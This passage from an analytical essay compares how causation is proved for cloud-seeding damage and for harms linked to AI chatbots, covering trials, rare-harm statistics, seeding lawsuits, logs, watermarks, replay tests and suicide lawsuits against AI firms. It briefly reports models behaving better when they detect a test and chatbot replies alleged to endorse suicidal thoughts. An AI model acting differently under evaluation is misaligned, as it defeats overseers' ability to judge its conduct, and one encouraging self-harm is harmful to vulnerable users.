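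Chance could also plausibly explain the result. The trial had 2,379 students, but the researchers randomised only 30 instructors, and students of the same instructor share the same teaching and marking. Cloud-seeding experiments have a similar problem, because 49 rain gauges under one storm provide data on only one storm. If a tenth of the variation in grades comes from differences between instructors, the trial provides about as much information as one with 270 individually randomised students. A trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about a third of a standard deviation or more. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by pairing similar courses before randomising, but with so few instructors, one unusually strict marker could still affect the result substantially.

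Even if the fall in grades is real, it is the effect of the assistant as Maryland set it up. The university built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and instructors chose its course materials and settings. Only two instructors ended the term using the mode that guides students towards an answer instead of giving it. So although the model is known, the trial can't separate the developer's share of the effect from the deployer's. To do that, the researchers would have needed to randomise the settings as well.

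*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports the opposite result, a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The researchers measured it mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams, in which students could not use AI. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year study in schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor on the Khan Academy learning site. Gains were similar to those from the site without AI. Nearly every student tried the tutor, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised.

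More trials might not converge on one figure, because AI tools differ and teachers use them in different ways. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford University review, counts 52 studies that can show cause and effect, up from 20 in its March edition, but still warns against generalising from them to American schools as a whole.

### Harms too rare for an ordinary trial

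Researchers can measure grades and opinions in every participant, but suicide and psychosis are much rarer, so studying them requires many more people.

In many countries, roughly 10 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If a chatbot raised that rate to 11, a study would need millions of person-years to detect the increase. For a rare event that either happens or doesn't, the coefficient of variation in the seeding formula is about one divided by the square root of the rate, which here is 100. The formula then gives 15.7 × (100 / 0.1)², or 15.7 million person-years in each group. The exact figure is about 16.5 million, because the variation is slightly greater at the higher rate. Researchers would then expect 1,650 deaths in one group and 1,815 in the other. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 59, so the expected difference of 165 is 2.8 times the standard error,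 the ratio on which the formula is based.

The eight-week persuasion experiment covered about 490 person-years. At a rate of 10 deaths per 100,000 person-years, about 0.05 deaths would be expected among its participants.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so a year-long trial with two groups of 16.5 million would involve about 3% of them. OpenAI could not easily assign people to go without AI, since they could open a rival's chatbot, but it could randomly assign users to two versions of its own. To learn who had died, it would still have to match accounts to death records, and an account may hold little more than an email address. An outside researcher can neither assign the versions nor see the logs, and paying 33 million volunteers a dollar a week for a year would cost $1.7 billion.

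A study needs fewer person-years when the event is more common. Among people with a 1% yearly risk, detecting the same 10% relative increase takes about 165,000 person-years per group, a hundredth as many. A provider that can recognise users in distress could run a trial of this size, but it would be hard to defend withholding a safeguard that it believes will save lives. It would be fairer to release a new safeguard in stages, starting with randomly chosen users, and compare them with those still waiting.

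### What a company's counts measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, multiplies the first figure by 900 million weekly users to get 630,000 people. The same calculation for the second figure gives 1.35 million.

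Hilbert presents the 630,000 as a sign of the harm AI does when it fails, and omits OpenAI's qualification that the signs are only possible ones. But the number would be large even if ChatGPT harmed nobody. In any group of 900 million people, some will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and people in distress may be more likely to want someone to talk to. The count includes people ChatGPT made worse, people it helped and people it didn't affect. To estimate ChatGPT's effect from this count, OpenAI would need to know how many of the same people would have been in that state without it, just as a cloud-seeding operator needs to know how much rain would have fallen anyway.

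The counts themselves are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that its detection system has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases, and when a condition is rare, even a low error rate can greatly inflate the count. If the system wrongly flagged just 5 in every 10,000 healthy users, those errors would account for most of the 7 in 10,000 it reports. Clinicians who judged whether the model's responses in such conversations were desirable agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. The categories overlap, so their counts can't be added together, and OpenAI expects its definitions to change, so a rise or fall from one year to the next may come from a change in measurement.

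OpenAI also reports that an update to its GPT-5 model cut unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80% across several kinds of sensitive conversation. This measures the model's behavior. Better replies probably lead to less harm, but how much less depends on what people do after reading them.

Outside researchers can also measure how AI systems behave. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent evaluator, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI systems from several companies. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide. Researchers running such a test know exactly which system they are testing and can repeat the test. Because the users are simulated, the results can show that one model gives more dangerous replies than another, but not how many people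 either has harmed.

### Grades and jobs without a control group

Without a randomised experiment, researchers usually compare how outcomes changed in a group that AI should have affected more and in one that it should have affected less. This method is called difference-in-differences. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) describes an earlier study that used it on about 36,000 students at an Israeli university. The study compared courses marked mainly on take-home work, where students could use AI, with other courses. After ChatGPT appeared, average grades in the take-home courses rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 relative to the others. The 2026 paper objects that the earlier study classified each year's version of a course separately, so a course could change groups when its assessment changed, and a change in assessment can alter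 grades by itself.

The estimate also concerns the arrival of AI in general. The researchers used ChatGPT's release to date that arrival, but they did not observe which tool a student used or whether the student used one at all.

Economists face both problems when they study employment, which Bengio and colleagues class among the systemic risks of AI. They can rate occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do, then compare hiring in highly exposed occupations with hiring elsewhere. Suppose employment falls by 6% in the first group and 2% in the second. Economists using this method would attribute the 4-point difference to AI, assuming that both groups would otherwise have moved together. But interest rates rose sharply while chatbots were spreading, and software companies are both highly exposed to AI and sensitive to borrowing costs. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing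 workers within the same firm, where borrowing costs are the same for all of them. They still have to assume that the firm had no other reason to cut one kind of job before another.

The less exposed occupations are not a clean control either. People who can't find work as programmers apply for other jobs, which may raise employment in the comparison group and lower its wages. Comparisons between firms have the same problem. Suppose two rival companies have 100 workers each and only one adopts AI. It wins customers from the other and grows to 105 workers, while its rival shrinks to 90. Together they have lost five jobs, but a comparison that used the rival as the control would suggest that AI had created jobs, because the adopter ended with 15 more workers.

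Comparing whole countries avoids some of this, because most competition for jobs takes place within a country. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But countries with high and low use also differ in income, industry and education, and an outsourcing firm in a country with few users can lose contracts to AI elsewhere.

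Dividing an effect on employment among suppliers is harder still. The main assistants became available at about the same time, firms often use several, and one company's model may run unseen inside another company's product. Market shares would not show how much each supplier contributed, since a supplier with a tenth of the customers may have sold to the firms that cut the most jobs. Better records of who used what would help, but they would not solve the whole problem, because the products are substitutes. If an employer would have replaced the same ten clerks with either of two assistants, removing one assistant would not have saved any of their jobs. By the but-for test, neither supplier caused the loss, although the clerks would have kept their jobs if neither product had existed.

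## Proving in court that seeding caused a loss

In every case that legal reviewers have collected, people who sued cloud seeders for damages either failed the but-for test or lost before the court reached it. Only Texas ranchers in the 1950s persuaded a court that seeding had changed their weather. They won a ban on seeding over their own land but no money.

### What a claimant must prove

To win damages in a US court, a claimant has to prove a loss, show that the seeder caused it, and establish a ground of liability, which is a legal reason for making the seeder pay. The standard is the preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each point must be more likely than not. Davis and St.-Amand, in *Proof of Legal Causation in Weather Modification Litigation*, describe four possible grounds:

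- Trespass is intentionally causing something to enter another person's land. Courts had applied it to throwing water onto a neighbour's property, but never to causing rain.
- Nuisance is substantial harm to someone's use of their land. The court weighs that harm against the value of the seeding project.
- Negligence is carelessness. Other experts have to testify that the seeder fell below the standards of the profession.
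- Abnormally dangerous activity covers things like blasting. It brings strict liability, under which the claimant does not have to prove carelessness.

Claimants prefer strict liability, but they must still prove that seeding caused their loss. Ray Jay Davis, a law professor who followed seeding cases for more than two decades, noted that lawyers tended to plead every legal theory they could think of. Around 1991, he concluded in *Black Clouds and Silver Iodide* that claimants had failed because they could not prove causation, not because they chose the wrong theory. In at least one exception, a California court dismissed a claim because it rested on strict liability. The claimant was a Los Angeles church that lost its buildings in a 1978 flood and blamed the county's seeding.

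Flood damage is plainly a loss, but rain that never fell is a loss only if the landowner had a right to it, and judges have disagreed about that. In *Slutsky v. City of New York* (1950), resort owners sought to stop the city's rainmaking, and Judge Pecora ruled that they had no property right in the clouds or the moisture in them. In 1958, a Texas appeals court held that landowners are entitled to whatever rain nature would provide from the clouds over their land. The same proof of lost rain might therefore support a claim in Texas and fail in New York. In *State Regulation of Weather Modification*, Davis gives these rulings little weight as precedents because they contradict each other and came from cases about stopping seeding, not compensating people for its effects.

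### The Michigan hailstorm

A jury in Caro, Michigan, decided *Reinbold v. Sumner Farmers* in November 1974. Davis and St.-Amand's account of the trial is unusually detailed but not neutral, because Pierre St.-Amand had testified for the defence.

During a drought in 1971 and 1972, Sumner Farmers sponsored a rainmaking project over three counties in central Michigan. Its contractor, a company run by the well-known commercial rainmaker Irving Krick, set up 22 ground generators in and around the target area, including one at Holland, near Lake Michigan. On 11 July 1972, the Holland generator ran from midnight to 11 a.m. and released 5.5 grams of silver iodide. Between 2 and 4 p.m. that day, a violent storm hit Michael Reinbold's farm, 145 miles from Holland and about 50 miles east of the target area. Some hailstones were as big as golf balls. Reinbold put his loss, after insurance, at $37,500.

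Reinbold pleaded all four grounds of liability. He also asked for an injunction to stop the seeding and for a class action, which would have let him sue on behalf of his neighbours as well as himself. A judge refused the class action in 1973, and the neighbours waited to see how Reinbold's own claim turned out.

Nobody disputed who had run the generator, so the outcome of the trial depended on whether the silver iodide had reached the farm by the time of the storm and, if it had, whether the storm would have happened anyway.

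Where the plume went depended on the wind at different heights. Near the ground, the night wind blew from the south and southeast and carried the silver iodide north. At 3,000 feet, the wind blew from the west at 16 knots, roughly towards the farm. An inversion reached from the ground to about 1,000 feet. In an inversion, air gets warmer with height, so air near the ground cannot rise through it.

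Reinbold's expert, the meteorologist J. Vern Hales, used a standard method for chimney smoke to calculate how the plume would spread. He assumed that by 8 a.m. a westerly wind was carrying the plume from a height of only 200 to 500 feet. On that assumption, the plume reached the farm in time for the storm, with 390 to 2,800 particles in each cubic metre of air at the base of the cloud. Krick calculated that the inversion had trapped the plume until between 10:30 and 11:00. By his account, the silver iodide was still mixing into small clouds over the target area at 2 p.m.

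At 16 knots, air takes about eight hours to travel 145 miles. By this rough estimate, silver iodide released at 8 a.m. would have arrived just before 4 p.m., as the storm was ending, and a release three hours later would have arrived at about 7 p.m., after the storm was over.

Hales based his early start on Krick's own testimony that upper winds can reach down to within a few hundred feet of the ground. Krick replied that he had been answering a general question, not one about that morning or about air with an inversion. Hales, an expert on inversions, had told the jury that they hold material down. St.-Amand added that the handbook for the chimney method warned against using it beyond a kilometre or two, and Hales had applied it out to about 200 kilometres.

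Hales argued that the silver iodide could have caused the storm by making small clouds grow into large ones, because water releases heat as it freezes. Reinbold's side also cited a federal report, which said that adding too few particles might produce more large hailstones. Hales also argued that a storm this severe was unlikely to be natural. Another of Reinbold's witnesses produced climate records suggesting that three inches of rain in one storm should occur there less than once a century, and this storm had filled a five-inch gauge.

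The defence responded by pointing to other storms. Radar showed large thunderclouds that day as far west as the Rocky Mountains. Five days later, with no seeding anywhere in Michigan, hail piled up to six inches deep in Reinbold's own county and closed roads. A rare storm is evidence of seeding only if seeding makes such storms more likely, and Reinbold still had to prove that it does.

St.-Amand also testified that the air over a continent carries plenty of natural particles on which water can freeze, and that these would have greatly outnumbered Krick's. The defence then showed the jury a small vial holding five grams of silver iodide. Davis and St.-Amand thought it one of the most effective exhibits in the trial, but it was weak evidence, because a gram of silver iodide can yield trillions of particles. A better version of the argument estimates how much water the silver iodide would have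 added. Rainmaker, the drone company, estimates that about 374 grams added 57.6 acre-feet of water over Alaska in August 2026. At that rate, 5.5 grams would add less than one acre-foot, or about a hundredth of a millimetre over the five-by-six-mile area that the hail covered. The comparison is loose, since a thunderstorm behaves very differently from the Alaskan clouds.

The jury found for Krick, the judge refused the injunction, and Reinbold did not appeal. He had already agreed to release Sumner Farmers from the case. The weakest part of his argument was the claim that the silver iodide had traveled from Holland to the farm, which required the plume to escape the inversion hours before the inversion broke up. But he would probably have lost even if the silver iodide had reached the farm, because he had no well-supported explanation of how so little of it could cause severe hail.

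### Other lawsuits

Only about a dozen cloud-seeding cases went to trial in the 25 years before 1974. The table lists the main cases, beginning with one that predates modern cloud seeding.

| Case | Date | Claim | Outcome | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims against San Diego | 1916 flood | Nearly $1 million, after the city hired the rainmaker Charles Hatfield and a dam washed out | Dismissed | The court called the rain an act of God |
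| *Slutsky v. New York* | 1950 | An order to stop the city's seeding | Refused | No proof of irreparable injury |
| Upstate claims against New York City | November 1950 storm | Up to $2 million for flood damage | Court threw out more than 110 suits | The title of the summons did not name the city |
| *Southwest Weather Research v. Rounsaville* (Texas) | 1958, upheld 1959 | An order to stop hail suppression over ranches | Temporary injunction | Ranchers' testimony that seeding destroyed clouds |
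| *Adams v. California* (Yuba City) | 1955 flood, decided 1964 | Damages for a flood that killed people and destroyed property | Seeding claim failed | No proven link between seeding and flood |
| *Reinbold v. Sumner Farmers* (Michigan) | 1974 | $37,500 for crops | Verdict for the seeder | No proof of causation |
| *Lunsford v. United States* (Rapid City) | 1972 flood, dismissed 1982 | About $1.7 million for deaths and property | Dismissed | Class action refused; government claimed immunity |

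In Texas, farmers paid for flights to suppress hail, and ranchers said the flights deprived them of rain. Davis believes the trial judge got the facts wrong by relying on the ranchers' testimony when scientific evidence suggested that properly conducted hail suppression does not reduce rain. The ranchers also had less to prove than Reinbold because they were asking for a temporary order, so they did not have to say how much rain they had lost or what it was worth.

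The Yuba City claimants sued the state of California, the Pacific Gas and Electric Company and its seeding contractor, North American Weather Consultants. Both sides waived a jury because the evidence was so technical. The litigation cost at least $300,000, eight times what Reinbold was claiming.

The upstate New York claims never produced a ruling on whether seeding caused the rain. The Harvard Crimson's *Resorts Sue Howell* reported that 117 plaintiffs accused New York City's rainmaker, Wallace Howell, of trespass and negligence over a torrential storm on 25 and 26 November 1950. According to *Judge Dismisses Rainmaking Suits*, also in the Crimson, the judge ruled only on the wording of the summons.

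No damages award has turned up since. Davis found none in his reviews of 1987 and about 1991. Conklin and Blount's *Bad Policy Runs Downhill* (2025) also reviews the case law and reports none, and the Texas injunction is the only seeding case it lists where claimants proved causation. It came out before the Texas flood of July 2025, which some people blamed on seeding, so it does not cover any lawsuits that followed.

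### The Rapid City flood

On the night of 9 June 1972, a month before Reinbold's storm, a flash flood in the Black Hills of South Dakota killed 238 people, many of them in Rapid City, and destroyed more than $150 million of property. That afternoon, researchers from the South Dakota School of Mines and Technology had flown two seeding missions nearby, releasing about 320 kilograms of powdered salt under a contract with the federal Bureau of Reclamation.

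*The Aftermath of the 1972 Rapid City Flood* sets out the arguments that the defence prepared. Its author, Arnett Dennis, worked at the institute that did the seeding, so he was defending his colleagues and himself. Nearly all the water that flooded the city fell on 130 square kilometres between two dams. Most of that area had only light rain before 6 p.m., and the last seeding ended at 5:37 p.m. One seeded group of clouds crossed into the creek's basin, but only in the last few minutes that researchers tracked it.

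Dennis, in *Cloud Seeding and the Rapid City Flood of 1972*, estimates that the seeded clouds produced about 6,000 acre-feet of rain, less than 2% of the 400,000 to 500,000 acre-feet that fell across the Black Hills that day. This percentage may understate seeding's contribution to the flood, because the city flooded from rain on one small basin. It also leaves out any effect that the seeded clouds had on later storms.

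Dennis also compared each seeded group of clouds with the rainfall expected from its height, using a formula based on data from the project's other clouds. One group produced about 1.6 million tonnes of rain, 2.2 million less than predicted, and the other produced 5.5 million, half a million more than predicted. Neither difference shows what seeding did that day, because the radar estimates could be wrong by 25 to 50% and the formula describes averages.

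The governor appointed a three-man Board of Inquiry, which concluded that the result would have been the same without seeding. Its members were St.-Amand, Davis and Robert Elliott, the long-time president of North American Weather Consultants, the company sued over the Yuba City flood. All three knew the subject well, but none was a disinterested outsider. The board criticised the decision to launch the second flight. It also calculated that only 1.4 tonnes of water had condensed on the salt, a billionth of the day's rain. Dennis agreed with the board's conclusion but calls this figure irrelevant, because the salt was meant to form large drops that would collect many others as they fell.

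No court heard this evidence. In 1975 the families of five victims and someone who had lost property sued the federal government for $1,725,000. Federal law allows claims for negligence by government employees but not by contractors, so the families argued that the bureau's staff had failed to supervise the seeding. The courts refused to let them sue on behalf of all the victims. Davis explains in *The June 1972 Black Hills Flood and the Law* that this made the case hard to fund, since a few families would have had to pay for the lawyers and expert witnesses. Two professors of meteorology told Dennis that they had declined to testify that seeding could have caused the flood. After years of argument over government immunity, the court dismissed the case in 1982. Conklin and Blount nevertheless state as fact that the seeding caused the flood, and cite Dennis, who argues the opposite.

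### Projects that stopped anyway

New York City won the *Slutsky* case in May 1950 but soon stopped seeding, probably for political reasons, according to Davis's *Four Decades of American Weather Modification Law*. He concludes that opponents halted some projects in the 1950s by suing, threatening to sue and lobbying legislators, even though no court ordered a seeder to pay.

The flood at Rapid City had a longer-lasting effect. The School of Mines institute finished its 1972 fieldwork and never seeded another cloud for the Bureau of Reclamation. Until the flood, bureau officials had apparently assumed they could not be liable for a contractor's mistakes. In its next major experiment on similar clouds, in Montana in 1979 and 1980, the bureau put its own employee in charge and seeded clouds too small to produce more than sprinkles. Some bureau employees told Dennis they had chosen Montana over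 Kansas partly because tornadoes were less likely in Montana.

The Rapid City flood also influenced legislation. An Illinois law drafted with the flood in mind required operators to state in advance the conditions under which they would stop seeding, and other states copied the idea. Regulators could treat seeding as potentially dangerous without a court ruling that it was.

It is hard to say how many projects ended because of lawsuits. The Nixon administration was cutting the bureau's atmospheric research in 1973 anyway, and sponsors often lose interest when the rain returns. Opponents challenged a Montana seeding permit in 1974, but the sponsor cancelled the project because enough snow and rain had fallen, and the court then dismissed the case. In Michigan, Krick kept seeding while Reinbold's case was pending.

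### Advertised effects and admitted ones

An operator has to persuade customers that seeding works and then, if someone sues, persuade a court that it did not cause the damage. New York City, which had paid Howell $100 a day to make rain, was in this position within a year or so. *Howell Rainmaking Brings Suits Of 2 Million Dollars Against. NYC* (1951), a November article in The Harvard Crimson, reported that the city was now spending public money to show that the experiment had failed. Two of the city's investigators questioned researchers at a meeting of meteorologists, and the article quoted their explanation: "We gotta find out, did we make rain or didn't we."

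In the Michigan trial, the president of Sumner Farmers and a county agricultural agent testified that crop yields in the target area had about doubled in the years Krick seeded. They opposed an injunction, and the project's benefits were relevant to whether the court should grant one. Krick's side also argued that the project could not have had any detectable effect on Reinbold's storm. The two claims are compatible, since Krick expected his silver iodide to work within 30 or 40 miles of a generator and the farm was 145 miles from Holland. But the evidence that seeding had raised yields was no better than the evidence that it had caused the damage, and the end of the drought would have raised yields even without seeding.

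After the Rapid City flood, the director of the School of Mines institute called it ridiculous to think that a few hundred pounds of table salt could cause twelve inches of rain. Newspapers used similar arguments, including the board's figure of 1.4 tonnes, against the institute's whole attempt to increase rainfall. But a week after the flood, Krick wrote privately to a farming editor that the seeding had quite possibly triggered it, although his own company would be in court over a storm within months. He later explained that he objected to releasing particles from aircraft into moist tropical air, which was not the method he used in Michigan.

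Davis and St.-Amand warned operators that claimants would use the operators' past claims of effectiveness against them. Before a US trial, each side can obtain the other's relevant records through discovery, and a lawyer can also show published reports to a jury. They advised operators not to record anything as fact unless they were prepared to defend it in court. Davis had predicted in 1970 that better techniques and records would bring more lawsuits and more success for claimants, but more than half a century later claimants have not had that success.

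Fear of being quoted in court may also make records worse. On the afternoon of the flood, Dennis asked the project's director whether to cancel the second flight because heavy rain was forecast overnight. They decided to go ahead but not to seed over the hills. Defence lawyers later told Dennis that their position would have been stronger if nobody had raised the question. The researchers also cut a discussion of rain formation from their report on the flood's weather, and the threat of lawsuits kept them from answering critics in public.

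An operator that advertises a modest effect, such as 10% more snow over a winter, can consistently deny having caused a particular flood, although it still has to explain why 10% more rain on the day could not have mattered. Modern operators are making more specific claims. Rainmaker's figure for Alaska is an estimate of the water added in one storm, with the dates and flight paths. A claimant would need this kind of evidence, and Reinbold did not have it. The company could object that the figure is uncertain, but it would then be disputing its own estimate.

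Davis notes that the difficulty of proving what seeding caused protects operators from blame but also keeps them from claiming credit. If a power company seeds the mountains and a farmer downstream takes the extra water, the company must prove that the water was there because of its seeding.

### Was there any harm to prove?

Claimants may have lost because seeding did them no harm. Davis argued in 1970 that lawsuits were few partly because very few individuals had probably suffered losses, and seeding's small average effects on rainfall make that plausible. But claimants could have lost nearly every case even if seeding had done real damage.

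Suppose that 10 of every 100 storms would break a levee without seeding, and that slightly heavier rain from seeding raises this to 14. Seeding then causes four of the 14 floods, but nobody can tell which four, so each flooded household can show only a 29% chance that seeding was responsible. The preponderance standard requires a probability above 50%, so all 14 households lose, including the four that seeding flooded.

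Conklin and Blount make a similar point but use the wrong numbers. They list estimates of how much seeding increases precipitation, from 2% to nearly 29%, and note that none comes close to the 51% needed for but-for causation. But those estimates measure extra precipitation, whereas the probability that seeding caused a flood depends mainly on how close the water would have come to the top of the levee without seeding.

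The verdicts also do not measure what seeding did. Most of the New York suits ended because of a badly titled summons, and the Rapid City families never got to argue causation. A trial as expensive as Yuba City's would not have been worth bringing for someone with a loss the size of Reinbold's. People who suffered small losses, or never learned about the seeding, do not appear in the record.

Some of the cases are clearer when examined individually. The evidence that Krick did not cause Reinbold's hailstorm is fairly strong, even allowing for St.-Amand's role in the trial and the account of it, because large storms formed that day far beyond the reach of Krick's generators. At Rapid City, the timing and location of the rain make a direct effect unlikely. Dennis concedes that he cannot rule out a subtler one, such as an early downdraught in one seeded cloud that changed the clouds after it.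 Small disturbances in the atmosphere can grow into large differences over several days, so nobody could disprove such a link. He points out that the same reasoning would implicate airline flights and farming. There is no finding either way on the upstate New York claims. The Texas ranchers got a finding in their favour, but the judge had no experiment or measurement of lost rain, only evidence that a scientist would hesitate to accept.

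## Linking a harm to a particular AI system

The jury in the Michigan hailstorm trial had only experts' estimates of where the silver iodide had gone, whereas both sides in a chatbot lawsuit often have a word-for-word record of what the user received. The claimant must still prove which system produced the output, that a better design would not have produced it, that the output changed what the user did, and that the defendant is legally responsible for the system.

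### Which system produced the output

A chatbot provider normally stores each conversation under the user's account, and a family can read it there or obtain it through discovery. Charbel Habib is a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, he said that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The full log could show whether Mathias or ChatGPT introduced these words, which the count alone does not.

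A transcript may not identify the exact system, because a product such as ChatGPT runs on many models over the years. An investigator also needs the model's version number, the hidden instructions the deployer added, the safety filters in use, and anything the assistant had saved from earlier chats. The provider holds these records, so an outsider usually needs a court's help to get them.

Other outputs, such as a cloned voice on the telephone or a fake news article, circulate without any log, so some developers add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. In one method for text, the software uses a secret key to label about half of the possible next words "green" at each step, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose one. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green words. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would be green by chance, with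 a standard deviation of about 7. A text of the same length with 140 green words is more than five standard deviations above that, so it almost certainly came from a system using the key. For images and video, some tools instead attach provenance data, a digitally signed record of which tool made the file and when.

Watermarks and provenance data are both easy to lose. Rewording a text removes most of its watermark, and a screenshot does not keep the provenance data. A short message has too few words to test for a watermark. The absence of a mark proves little, since many systems never add one.

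Logs are also lost when users delete chats or providers erase them on a schedule to protect privacy. A US firm that can foresee a lawsuit must preserve the relevant records. If a federal judge finds that the firm destroyed them to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the firm. But a family may learn about the chats only months after a death, when the provider has already deleted them on schedule.

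Engineers can run a retired model again if the firm has kept its weights, the numbers that training produced. Without the weights, they can still read in the log what the model wrote, but nobody can test why it wrote it.

The evidence is weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on a private machine. The developer has no log of the conversation, and the user can turn off any watermark added while the text is generated. Investigators who have the computer can compare the model file's digital fingerprint with that of the published release. If the user has retrained the model, the fingerprints won't match, and the developer can argue that the user's changes caused the output.

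### Whether a better design would have answered differently

Engineers can test whether an alleged defect in a chatbot made a harmful reply more likely by rerunning the conversation. They load the version the user had, restore its instructions and saved memory, feed in the messages up to the disputed reply, and generate 1,000 replies, which vary because chatbots choose words partly at random. They then repeat the test on a version with the alleged defect corrected. Reviewers who don't know which version produced each reply count the harmful ones.

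Suppose that the system as sold gives 120 harmful replies in 1,000 and the corrected version gives 6. Even if the corrected version would have gone wrong on every one of those 6 occasions when the original did, the defect accounts for the other 114. The probability that it produced the harmful reply is therefore at least

(120 − 6) / 120 = 95%

The 95% confidence interval for this figure runs from about 89% to 98% with 1,000 replies from each version, and would narrow to between 94% and 96% with 10,000 from each. By comparison, seven winters of the Israel-4 experiment could not establish whether seeding had raised or lowered rainfall.

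The calculation is less favourable to a claimant when the conversation is long. Suppose it contains 200 replies, each equally likely to be harmful. The system as sold would give about 24 harmful replies and the corrected version about one. But the corrected version would still have a 70% chance of giving at least one harmful reply. If one was enough to cause the injury, the probability that the defect was responsible falls to about 30%. If the injury came from the accumulation of replies, that probability remains high. Rerunning the system cannot show which is true, because the answer depends on the user.

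Engineers also cannot faithfully replay a long conversation with a corrected version of the system, because the user's later messages responded to replies that the corrected version would have written differently. They can simulate the user, as Transluce did in its tests of crisis conversations, but the result then depends on how well the simulation imitates the real user, who may have died.

The two sides will also argue about what counts as a corrected version. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would give no harmful replies, but no helpful ones either. A fair comparison needs a design that the firm could reasonably have used at the time. Hilbert cites several models' scores on KORA, a test of how safely AI systems treat children. In its category for emotional grooming and manipulation, GPT-4o scored 8%, the later GPT-5.2 scored 90%, and the still later GPT-5.4 scored 77%.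 Hilbert concludes that such differences reflect commercial choices, not technical limits. The drop from 90% to 77% supports this, since OpenAI already had a model that did better. The rise from 8% is weaker evidence, because OpenAI may not have known how to build the better model when it released GPT-4o.

Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave better in an invented scenario than it did with customers. Replaying the stored conversation avoids much of this problem, because the model receives the same input as before. But an outside expert with access only through the programming interface may be unable to restore ChatGPT's own instructions and memory, and would then be testing a different system.

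### Whether the output changed what the person did

The 95% is only the probability that the defect caused the reply. Suppose that, among people in similar distress, 4 in 1,000 die within a month of receiving a harmful reply and 3 in 1,000 die within a month of receiving a safe one. By the same method, the probability that the reply caused a particular death is 25%. If the two probabilities are independent, the probability that the defect caused the death is 0.95 × 0.25, or about 24%. For this to exceed 50%, a harmful reply would have to slightly more than double the risk. Nobody knows the real rates, and measuring them would take far more people than any trial has enrolled.

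Harm is harder to link to a chatbot than to cloud seeding. Seeding works through the same physical processes in every cloud, so experiments on some storms can help explain another. With a chatbot, two people may react to the same words in opposite ways, and the user's own messages help determine what it writes. A chat log can show whether the user already had a suicide plan and how soon after a reply they acted, but not what else happened that day or what they would have done after a different answer. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, although they make exceptions, for instance where the defendant had a duty to protect the person.

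Juries do not have to put a number on the link between a product and a harm. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a 20-year-old woman sued over harm that she traced to using social media as a child. The case concerned apps such as Instagram and YouTube, not chatbots, but it raised the same question about human behaviour. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) asked whether the company's negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." On 25 March 2026 the jury answered yes, and gave the same answer about Meta's failure to warn users. A lawyer's analysis of the verdict published by Thomson Reuters (2026) notes that a substantial factor need not be the only cause. The claimant therefore did not have to rule out her own background as a contributor. California courts generally also require that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, but the form did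 not ask for a separate finding on that.

According to So (2026), in *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, Meta maintained that nobody can trace teenagers' mental health problems to one app. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended $3 million more as punishment. Good Morning America reported that ten jurors sided with the claimant on every question and two with the companies. The verdict shows that a jury can accept this kind of causal claim, but it does not show that the science is settled. In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused the companies a new trial. Meta appealed on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July.

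Megan Garcia brought *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had become attached to a character on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personas. Hilbert quotes one of the character's messages: "Please come home to me as soon as possible, my love." In 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which the First Amendment might have protected. She did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death, because a judge at that stage considers whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had considered the evidence.

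The question remains open in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025. OpenAI answered that Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Those messages are relevant but not decisive, since the same conversations could also contain harmful replies. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the case among a group of lawsuits against OpenAI. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 of them and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the claimants in the coordinated cases allege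 ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and no jury had yet decided one.

Coordination lets the lawyers share experts and documents about the model, most of which concern whether a better-designed model would have replied differently. Each family still has to prove separately that the replies changed what its own relative did. The Rapid City families could not share costs this way.

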